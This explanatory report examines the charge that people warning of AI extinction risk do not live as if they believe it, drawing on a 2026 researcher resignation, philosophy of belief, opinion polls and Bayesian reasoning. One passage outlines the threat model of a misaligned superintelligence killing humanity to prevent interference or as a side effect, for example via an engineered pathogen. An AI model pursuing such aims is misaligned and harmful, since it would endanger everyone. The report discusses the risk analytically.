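# The "you don't act like you believe it" argument against concern about AI risk

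## The charge and the people who make it

Critics often say that people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone do not live as though they believe it. They point out that these people work at AI companies, have children, save for retirement and hold ordinary shares, and infer that the warnings are insincere or wrong. In this report, "the charge" means that argument, and a "warner" is anyone who publicly says that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or human extinction. People made versions of the charge before 2026, but it became common in September of that year, after a researcher left a leading AI company warning of extinction and colleagues who stayed said he was right.

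### The resignation of September 2026

On Tuesday, 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that he did this work first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence). He added that those who build AI "earnestly believe" that it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the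 dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI.

Other researchers had resigned with much the same message. Jan Leike's farewell post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) compares these figures with Coxon's in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and attributes part of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. Coxon's posts also drew a new kind of reply. Less than two hours later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote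 that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system's aims and behaviour to match what people want.) Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He called the risk from current models low.

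Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). In a post written in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. They continue, he wrote, partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing developers who would be less careful. He stays because he hopes his safety research will lower the odds of disaster.

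Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay proposing that companies pace AI development without halting it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the episode, paddo (2026) concluded that Amodei had accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite of the solution. The charge fell mostly on Hubinger, Marks and Amodei because they had not resigned, while Coxon had at least done something that the warning seems to call for.

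The journalist Derek Thompson had written the best-known version of the charge, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), a few hours before the news broke. It starts from what people in the industry had put in writing. Amodei had repeatedly urged a global pause, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that he supported plans to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 people, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which described a real risk that AI development could outpace human understanding and control. Thompson observes that most of them then went back to work, "pressing down on the accelerator with every fiber of their being" while begging the world to make them brake. He imagines an intelligent species in the far future reading these documents and concluding that the people who wrote them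 were delusional, convinced that they had no choice but to build the thing they feared.

### What the warners are afraid of

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. The extinction worry is that such systems will soon far surpass people, especially once they take over improving AI, and that nobody yet knows how to make them pursue what people want. A system that powerful with other aims might kill everyone deliberately, to stop people getting in its way, or as a side effect of pursuing those aims. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* compares the side-effect case to paving over an anthill to build a road, and names an engineered pathogen as the most plausible means.

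People who warn about AI risk often express their fear as a p(doom), slang for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is a judgement, not the result of a calculation like the ones insurers make for house fires. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has given 10% over the next 20 years as a reasonable figure, and on another occasion said more than 50% without giving a timeframe. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his figure alongside Hinton's estimates, although the phrase need not mean that anybody dies.

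Hubinger's answer was unusual mainly because of who gave it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This outcome is broader than the one Hubinger named, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are in the same range.

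Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the field hear the number differently. Almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and a listener who makes that comparison expects to see alarm but instead sees engineers who have mortgages and go to work as usual.

### The argument in five steps

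Critics rarely set the charge out in full. Written down, it runs as follows.

1. The warner says that an AI catastrophe is likely.
2. Anyone who believed that would do A.
3. The warner does not do A.
4. So the warner does not believe it.
5. So the rest of us need not believe it either.

Here A stands for an act, such as quitting a job. Step 4 follows logically from steps 2 and 3. Step 3 is usually a matter of record. Nobody disputes, for example, that Hubinger works at Anthropic. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 2, the bridge premise, which connects a belief to conduct. Critics leave out this step more often than any other. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports Hubinger's estimate and remarks that it came from a senior researcher at a company racing to build the systems he fears. Hall draws no conclusion, so a reader who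 feels a contradiction there has supplied the bridge premise without noticing.

Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would gladly burn his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity getting through alive, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a round-up of insiders' statements with the editors' retorts, asks whether they will do so when Anthropic's planned stock market listing brings in billions. But Thomas offered to give up his equity in exchange for a lower risk, and nobody had shown that destroying his shares would lower the risk at all. The retort works only if a believer would give up the money whether or not doing so reduced the risk.

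Step 1 also needs care, because the people warning about AI hold different views. Hubinger said that extinction was more than 10% likely within ten years, which does not make it likely in the everyday sense. He could still expect to be alive in 2036. Bensinger and colleagues call human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. These views may call for different conduct, and a critic who treats them as the same will expect one warner to act on the other's opinion.

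Unlike step 4, step 5 moves from a fact about a person to a conclusion about a technology, or at least about what others should think of it. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* contains an example. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The article gives the listener two options: dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that humanity should do nothing, or take the chief executives at their word. The danger could still be real even if Altman was unserious. Showing that he did not mean what he said would remove his word as a reason for worry, but not any other reasons, including the opinions of the academics in Alexander's survey, who do not run AI companies.

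### Four conclusions that critics draw

The same mismatch between words and conduct has led critics to at least four verdicts, and the verdicts do not all fit together.

One conclusion is that the people giving the warnings are lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads the talk of extinction as a way for insiders to say that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Coxon tried to head off this conclusion with his remark about marketing stunts.

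Other critics accept that the warners mean what they say but doubt that they see reality clearly. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and blames the environment where he worked. Thompson's imagined historians reach a similar conclusion. Critics tend to conflate two forms of self-deception. A person may sincerely hold a belief that people in a closed social circle talked him into, or he may only think he holds it, while his savings and plans show that he does not. Step 4 requires the second form. Hamiel objects to how Coxon came by his belief, and that objection would apply however Coxon behaved.

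A third verdict is moral. Earlier in the year, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had complained in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that AI companies solemnly describe the harms their models will do while acting helpless to prevent them. After the replies to Coxon he was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that employees of an American company say they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, and then declare no interest in stopping. The accusation has force only if they do believe it. Someone who privately thinks AI is harmless may be a fraud, but he is not knowingly risking anyone's life. So the moral verdict contradicts step 4, and a critic cannot consistently press both against the same person.

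People who warn about AI risk make the moral accusation too. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic does not behave sensibly given the worldview its own leaders express. Writing under his usual pen name in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he said that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because rivals would do it worse takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice. Unlike Seymour, who uses the gap between words and deeds to discount the words, Soares has no doubt that the danger is real and demands better deeds.

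The last verdict is that the warners are mistaken about AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, credits Coxon's thread with revealing something about what people inside the two companies think, but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Newport thinks that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. That is a claim about engineering, and it would be no stronger or weaker if every Anthropic employee resigned. A critic who calls the warners mistaken is making the charge only if the critic infers the mistake from their conduct.

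### What a believer would supposedly do

The episode shows how much depends on the choice of A. Coxon and Hubinger described the danger in nearly the same terms, but Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats this as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Each person believes that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least, and Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether that is reason enough to continue. Coxon urged other AI researchers, including his former colleagues, to think twice about what they were doing and to "call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But he was also criticized for leaving. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) asks whether it would have been better for everyone if he had worked on the problem from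 within. If believers are expected both to quit and to stay, nobody who works in AI and warns about its dangers can meet the standard.

Quitting is the most familiar demand, but critics also say that a believer would have no children or would stop paying into a pension. Economists prefer a financial version, such as Tyler Cowen's challenge to people who warn about AI to bet against the stock market. Goedecke writes that some people told those who think AI might kill everyone that sincere believers would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

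Each of these is a separate bridge premise, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Whether a believer would quit depends on what the lab would do without her. The premise about children depends on what a parent owes a child whose life may be short, and the one about pensions depends on how likely the saver is to live to draw the money. A bet against the market is useful only if it pays out while there is still something to buy. The premise about force assumes both that violence would reduce the danger and that a person who thought so would feel free to use it.

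## What it means to believe that a catastrophe is likely

Step 4 of the charge concludes from what a warner fails to do that she does not believe her warning. This inference assumes that believing something consists at least partly in acting in certain ways, and philosophers disagree about how large that part is. On some accounts, a warner who goes to the office and pays off a mortgage may fully believe her warning, while on others she half believes it or only thinks that she believes it.

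### Belief as readiness to act

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far she is prepared to act on it. Bets are the clearest case, but Ramsey thought that people bet all the time, and that anyone who walks to a station is betting that a train will run.

His main example is a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him the way. Let p be the traveller's confidence that he is on the right road, r the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of ending up in the wrong one, and c the cost of crossing the fields to ask. If he walks on, he can expect p × r + (1 − p) × w. If he asks, he gets r − c. The most he would pay to ask is the cost that makes these two amounts equal, which is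 (1 − p) × (r − w). An observer who knows that cost and the stakes can therefore work out his confidence:

p = 1 − c / (r − w)

Suppose a traveller would lose 100 minutes by taking the wrong road, and would spend up to 10 minutes asking a stranger who knew the way. Then he is 90% sure of his road. If the stranger probably doesn't know the area, and asking would only cut his doubt from 10% to 9%, he should spend no more than one minute on it. A critic who saw him walk past the stranger might conclude that he had no doubts, when in fact he had a 10% doubt that asking would do little to reduce.

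So even Ramsey's account does not by itself support step 4. To infer a belief from an act, the critic has to know what the person wants and how much the act would achieve, and the bridge premise usually leaves both out. Drake Thomas's offer to give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival does fit Ramsey's method, because it specifies both what he would give up and what he would gain.

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey stopped treating such numbers as psychological measurements and treated them as a consistency condition on people who try to get the best expected results from their acts. On that reading, a person who warns of catastrophe is inconsistent if her choices do not fit her stated probability, but the inconsistency does not show that her choices reveal her real belief and that the number misstates it.

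### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to feel and judge as well as to act. He borrows Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others that it is thin, objects when people deny it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. On this account, warning others is part of believing in a danger, and critics overlook this when they contrast a warner's words with her deeds.

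A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel imagines Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad, can recite the arguments and finds them compelling, yet trembles on the battlefield and takes steps to avoid dying. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Kaipeng believes death is not bad or that he doesn't. An accurate description has to set out which dispositions he has. Similarly, a warner might argue for the danger whenever it comes up and feel dread at each new model, but plan for old age without taking AI into account. She counts as believing in the danger for an editor who wants someone to argue one side of a debate, but perhaps not for a financial adviser.

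This account partly supports the critics. Schwitzgebel also describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but keeps underrating her black students. If he had to choose, he would ascribe the racist belief to her, since it better fits her daily behaviour. His later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that sincere endorsement without matching conduct falls short of full belief. So a critic could fairly say that some warners do not fully believe what they say, but the conclusion in step 4, that the warner does not believe it, is a stronger claim.

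Schwitzgebel's discussion of excuses also gives critics some support. A skater who fails to warn the others because the sun has blinded her still believes that the ice is thin. But without limits, excuses could rescue any claim about what someone believes. Roughly, Schwitzgebel would reject an excuse if accepting it made belief ascriptions useless for predicting and understanding people. "She stays because she thinks her research lowers the risk" is specific, and an outsider can compare it with the research she does. "Nothing she could do would help" would excuse any way of living, so it deserves more suspicion, although it may sometimes be true.

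Philosophers disagree about how to describe people like Kaipeng. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Darrell Rowbottom argues that a person's confidence may itself rise and fall with context. Someone who warns about AI could then put the risk at 10% while writing about it and near zero while choosing a new kitchen. Schwitzgebel replies that this leaves no way to say what that person thinks overall. He also doubts that a single number can capture a state of mind with so many dimensions. That is a reason to be careful with p(doom), which reflects what a person judges when asked but may reveal little about their habits or feelings.

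### Calm that runs against belief

In March 2007 a walkway with a glass floor opened about 4,000 feet above the bottom of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one visitor gripping the glass wall with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move to the transparent centre. Tamar Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that people who walk out onto the glass believe it will hold but also have an "alief", an automatic response that their surroundings set off whatever they believe. An alief combines an impression, a feeling and an urge to act, which here amount to something like "very high up, not safe, get off".

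Gendler distinguishes alief from other mismatches between belief and behavior. The frightened visitors are not trying to fool anyone, and they are not deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the floor is safe. They have not forgotten that it is safe, and they are not like someone playing Russian roulette who hopes that an unlikely bad outcome will not happen.

A warner may be in the reverse position. She believes there is danger, but her daily dealings with AI consist of typing into a window and getting useful answers, which don't make her want to run. Her calm is therefore weak evidence about what she believes.

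Alief does not excuse everything, though. In Gendler's account, belief still determines how the visitor would bet and how she behaves overall. People take out thirty-year mortgages slowly, after studying the figures, so an automatic response cannot explain why a warner takes one out. Schwitzgebel adds that habits respond to evidence. Someone who starts parking in a different place soon turns the correct way out of the office without thinking. If a warner has held her view for ten years and none of her spontaneous reactions have changed to match it, that is some reason to think she does not believe it very deeply.

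### Professing a belief and using it

A less flattering possibility is that the warner values holding the view more than she uses it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "belief in belief" in *Breaking the Spell* (2006). When a thing is hard to believe, it can be much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* (2007) develops the idea with a story from Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When his neighbours come to look, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for breathing, but he says it makes no sound. They suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, but he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of him expects an ordinary garage. He need not be lying, and may only be reluctant to stop seeing himself as the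 person who discovered the dragon.

Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. His test also applies to people who share his fears. In a social circle where a high p(doom) marks someone as serious, a person could become attached to the number without expecting anything in particular to happen. The test is hard to apply to a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, because someone who believes it should still mostly expect ten uneventful years. Her expectations about the next few models, or about what her employer will do when one misbehaves, would be better evidence of what she believes. There is some evidence that people inside the labs do anticipate trouble. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly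 making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Rural property would offer little protection against extinction, but people who expected nothing to happen would have little reason to look for it.

Neil Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes. A factual belief, such as that there are almonds in the cupboard, guides a person in every setting and supplies the background for what she imagines and supposes, and she gives it up when evidence contradicts it. Religious credence generally lacks these features. Van Leeuwen relies partly on experiments with the Vezo people of Madagascar, in which participants who had heard a story about a ritual were more likely than those who had heard a plain description of a corpse to say that a dead person could still see or think. He concludes that the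 setting activates the credence, while the factual belief that the corpse is lifeless stays active throughout.

Van Leeuwen lists political and theoretical beliefs among the attitudes that still need study, and says that anyone who extends his scheme must show that the features of factual belief are missing. He does not claim that people who warn about AI risk hold their view when they speak on podcasts but drop it when they make financial decisions.

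Schwitzgebel's objection to the original theory, in his review of Van Leeuwen's book *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also applies to the extension. Van Leeuwen gives the example of a churchgoer who blamed a demon for a shock from a coffeemaker but also had the coffeemaker repaired. Schwitzgebel answers that the repair is good evidence against complete certainty, but almost none against an ordinary belief held with about 75% confidence. Someone who is 75% sure that a demon caused the shock still has good reason to get the coffeemaker repaired. The objection is even stronger for AI, because someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely should make most of her plans for the other 90%, and to an observer those plans will look just like the plans of someone who doesn't believe in the risk.

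### Five explanations for the same gap

At least five different conditions can open a gap between words and conduct, and they have different consequences for step 4.

A founder might tell investors that his product could end the world to make it sound powerful, while privately thinking the idea is nonsense. He would be lying, and step 4 would be true of him.

People can deceive themselves about what they believe without trying to deceive anyone else. An engineer whose friends all expect catastrophe says that he expects it too, and feels sincere. But he avoids anything that might test the view, and is baffled when a colleague turns down a long fellowship because of it. Step 4 is roughly true of him as well. People can also deceive themselves into thinking they are less worried than they are. A researcher who has seen alarming results may persuade herself that everything is under control because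 she likes her job, and so act relaxed even though she is afraid.

A third researcher has concluded that she ought to resign. She has written the letter, but each quarter she puts off sending it until the next batch of shares vests. She is showing weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A critic might justly reproach her for this, but she believes the warning, so step 4 is false of her.

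An analyst partially believes, in Schwitzgebel's sense, that AI will probably kill everyone if she argues this at work and loses sleep over it, but advises her nephew about his career in 2050 without thinking of it. Step 4 is neither clearly true nor clearly false of her.

In the fifth case, a programmer sincerely puts the risk at 5% by 2040, gives some money to safety research and otherwise lives as before. Her conduct fits that low probability, and would seem inconsistent only to someone who took "5%" to mean "probably".

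### What a 10% risk asks of a person

Most people who warn about AI risk are closer to the programmer than their critics suggest, because they give a probability rather than claim certainty. Hubinger, for example, gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade.

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is roughly the chance that an American man of about sixty will die within the year from any cause. Men that age go to work, repair their roofs and look forward to their grandchildren's weddings. They also see doctors and write wills, and their friends would think it odd if they refused a cheap treatment that worked.

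Unlike a private risk of the same size, extinction would kill everyone else too, so anyone who cares about other people has more reason to work against it. One should therefore expect someone who warns of extinction to put more effort into reducing the danger than the comparison suggests, but the harm to others gives her no extra reason to stop ordinary upkeep such as repairing the roof.

Comparing AI risk to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing is misleading, because a nervous passenger can stay safe by not boarding. Someone who warns about AI is exposed to the same systems even if she resigns, sells her shares and moves to the country. The plane comparison draws on the same intuition as Gendler's remark that nobody with even a scintilla of doubt would willingly step onto the glass walkway. But conduct that would be absurd for a person who could escape the danger may be reasonable when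 escape is impossible.

Critics have a stronger case against people who give very high estimates and short timescales. If someone says that everyone will almost certainly be dead within five years, his twenty-year plans need an explanation. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and passes up every easy step that might help also has something to explain.

### The public as a test case

Few people warn about AI risk, and those who do have unusual jobs. Far more members of the public say that AI may destroy humanity, and most of them have changed nothing in their lives.

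Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. SmarterArticles reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Public First polled 2,064 adults for POLITICO in September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 17% called it almost certain. The rise from 53% to 63% means little, because "moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "likely", and "someday" could be centuries away.

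The clearest evidence of a gap between belief and action comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% called extinction from AI likely, while 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. About nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" overstates this, because a voter may care about AI but rank it third, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Still, naming an issue to a pollster requires no sacrifice, so the difficulty of acting on their belief doesn't explain these voters' answers.

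Action is scarcer outside surveys. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march through London by the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI described it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

Lying is a poor explanation because respondents gain nothing by inventing a fear. Belief in belief and religious credence do not fit well either. Both explanations work best when a view confers some merit or marks out a group, and a view that half the country shares is too common to do the latter. The answers also seem to change with events, while religious credence generally does not. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had grown since March of that year.

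Alief explains some of people's calm about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a better Google search. Search engines don't provoke instinctive fear. But people rank political issues by considered judgement, so alief does not explain why they rank AI so low.

Ramsey's account allows that a sincere believer might change little, because one voter can do almost nothing about AI. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025), a psychology paper, disputes the common assumption that beliefs are the main drivers of behaviour, and treats the step from a belief to an act as an inference that people have to make. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous but has no idea what to do about it has not made that inference. Ramsey's account cannot easily explain why people's survey answers conflict with one another. In the Yahoo/YouGov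 survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have thought both likely. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to combine into one view of the future.

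The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a separate YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% had the same concern about "a technology". Since AI is a technology, people with settled views should be at least as concerned about the broader category, though opinion may have shifted between the two polls. A participant in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that asking people how concerned they are probably biases the answers. Another comment there cited a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and added that there had been no great surge in votes for Europe's green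 parties.

Most of these respondents are best described as having a partial belief in Schwitzgebel's sense. They are disposed to say yes when asked, and many have some unease and a preference about policy. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Most seem to lack the other dispositions that make up full belief, such as drawing consequences from the belief, giving it weight against other concerns and bringing it up unprompted. No poll followed individuals through their daily lives, so this is a judgement about averages, and a minority may hold the belief in full.

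If the people who warn about AI risk were like these respondents, step 4 would be about half right. But Hubinger and Marks raise the danger unprompted, defend their view against critics, and work on the problem for a living. They have many more of the dispositions of Ryle's skater than someone who only ticks "somewhat likely" on a survey.

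## When conduct is evidence of what a person believes

Observers cannot directly inspect the dispositions of someone who warns about AI risk, so they have to judge from her conduct whether she believes her own warning. They may see, for example, that she has two children or that she spoke against a safety bill. Under probability theory, such conduct is evidence that she does not believe the warning only to the extent that people who believe it act that way less often than people who do not.

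### Two cases with invented numbers

The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to apply with odds. An observer who thinks it 80% likely that a warner is sincere gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. On learning what she has done, he multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the conduct is if she holds the belief, divided by how probable it is if she does not:

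new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The percentages in the next two cases are invented, and only show how the arithmetic works.

If 50% of people who sincerely warn about AI risk have children, compared with 60% of those who warn insincerely, the likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. Learning that someone who warns about AI risk has children therefore lowers the odds that she is sincere from 4:1 to about 3.3:1, and the probability from 80% to about 77%.

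Now suppose she has called a safeguard essential, such as outside testing of new models before release, and then lobbies against a law that would require it. If 10% of sincere warners and 50% of insincere ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds that she is sincere fall from 4 to 0.8, and the probability falls from 80% to about 44%.

In these terms, the bridge premise is that no believer would ever fail to do A. That makes the likelihood ratio zero, so the charge can reach certainty from a single fact, however confident we were in her sincerity before. Even a small exception changes the result. If one sincere warner in ten fails to do A, and every insincere one fails to, the probability that she means what she says drops from 80% to 29%, which is much lower but still a real chance.

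By the same rule, if an act lowers the probability that a person is sincere, not doing it must raise that probability. In the first case, learning that the warner has no children raises the probability from 80% to 83%. A critic who treats staying at a lab as a sign of insincerity must also treat quitting as a sign of sincerity.

Critics often list ordinary facts about the life of someone who warns about AI risk, such as the mortgage, the pension and the new kitchen. These facts are not independent, because people who settle down tend to have all of these whatever they think about AI. The whole list is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than its first entry, whereas ten independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 0.83 each would lower the probability that the person believes the warning from 80% to 39%.

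### Climate researchers who fly

Nobody knows the real rates for people who warn about AI. The nearest measured case comes from climate research, where critics have long complained that scientists fly to conferences about cutting emissions. For *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020), Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues surveyed 1,408 academics in 2017, in fields from environmental science to history and music. Axios' *Climate scientists are frequent flyers* (2020) reports that climate scientists took an average of five flights a year and other researchers four, and that the difference remained after the study accounted for fieldwork. An observer who judged belief by flights would conclude that climate scientists worry less about the climate than other researchers do.

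Another answer in the same survey points the other way. According to the University of Bath's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers first global study suggests*, 29% of climate researchers had chosen not to travel to a work event because of its carbon footprint, against 5% of other researchers. If the two groups stand in for believers and non-believers, skipping an event has a likelihood ratio of 5.8, enough to raise 80% confidence in someone's sincerity to 96%. But never having skipped one has a ratio of 71 ÷ 95, which lowers 80% only to 75%. Critics of people who warn about a risk rely heavily on omissions, but this one is weak evidence about any one climate researcher because most of them had never skipped an event.

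The two groups are a rough substitute for believers and non-believers, since many historians worry about the climate too. Only 14% of the academics contacted took part, and they reported on their own behaviour. The question also specified the motive, whereas a colleague who noticed a scientist's absence could not tell whether the reason was carbon emissions or illness. Still, the survey helps explain why flights are a poor guide to belief. Whitmarsh and colleagues found that attitudes predicted how willing researchers were to fly less, but family commitments and location better predicted how much they flew.

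Across a whole population, stronger belief can even go with less private action. Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth (2018) followed 600 American adults for a year and grouped them by their beliefs about climate change. The most concerned group gave the most support to government climate policy but was the least likely to report green habits. The sceptics opposed the policies and reported the most green habits. This is one sample and the behaviour was self-reported, but a critic who looked only at household behaviour would have ranked the groups' concern in reverse order. Someone who thinks that only governments can solve a problem may reasonably put her effort into policy.

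### Why a choice never reveals a belief alone

Suppose someone who warns about AI risk declines to give $100 to a campaign for an AI safety law. She may doubt that AI is dangerous. Or she may think the campaign is hopeless, or prefer to keep the $100. As with Ramsey's traveller, an observer can infer from her choice how confident she is only if he already knows what she wants and what she expects the donation to achieve.

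A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be her probability of catastrophe, e the share of the danger that she thinks her act would remove, v the most she would pay to remove the danger if it were certain, and c the cost of the act. She has reason to act when

p × e × v > c

Suppose she would give everything she owns, $1 million, to prevent a certain catastrophe, and thinks her $100 would remove one ten-thousandth of the danger. If she puts p at 10%, the gift is worth $10 to her, so she keeps her money. Even if she were certain of catastrophe, it would be worth exactly $100, and she would have no reason to prefer giving. We therefore can't infer anything about p from her refusal. If she thought the same $100 would remove one hundredth of the danger, giving would be worthwhile at any p above 1%, and a refusal would be hard to reconcile with her saying that p is 10%.

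Economists meet the same difficulty with revealed preference, the method of inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) gives the example of a woman who watches a run of coin flips and then accepts worse terms to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. She may enjoy betting on change, but far more plausibly she wrongly thinks that the other side is "due". To infer this from the flips and the bet, the observer also has to assume that she values a dollar equally whichever side comes up. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought they had mistaken the fair demand that economics be testable for a ban on mentioning states of mind.

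The problem looks worse still given a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) that behaviour alone never determines both a person's goals and how rationally they pursue them. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that try to work out what people want by watching them. A man who loses at chess every evening might want to win and play badly, or he might want to lose and be very good at it. Watching more games does not help, because both descriptions predict every move. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, since some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the point in terms of information. Goals and reasoning together contain more information than behaviour does, so nobody can recover both from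 behaviour alone. But an observer who already knows how rational a person is can infer their goals from their behaviour.

The proof concerns goals and rationality, but a critic of someone who warns about AI risk must also infer her beliefs from the same conduct. In practice, people make such inferences by bringing in outside assumptions, for instance that chess players usually want to win. They are also quite good at thinking of alternative explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants saw the route someone had taken to a place to eat and wrote down why he might have gone that way. They weren't told what he liked or whether he knew which places were open. They explained his route by his preferences or a false belief more often than by a change of mind under temptation. But when someone who warns about AI risk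 keeps her job, the critic tends to go straight to one explanation, that she does not believe the danger is real.

### What makes a test telling

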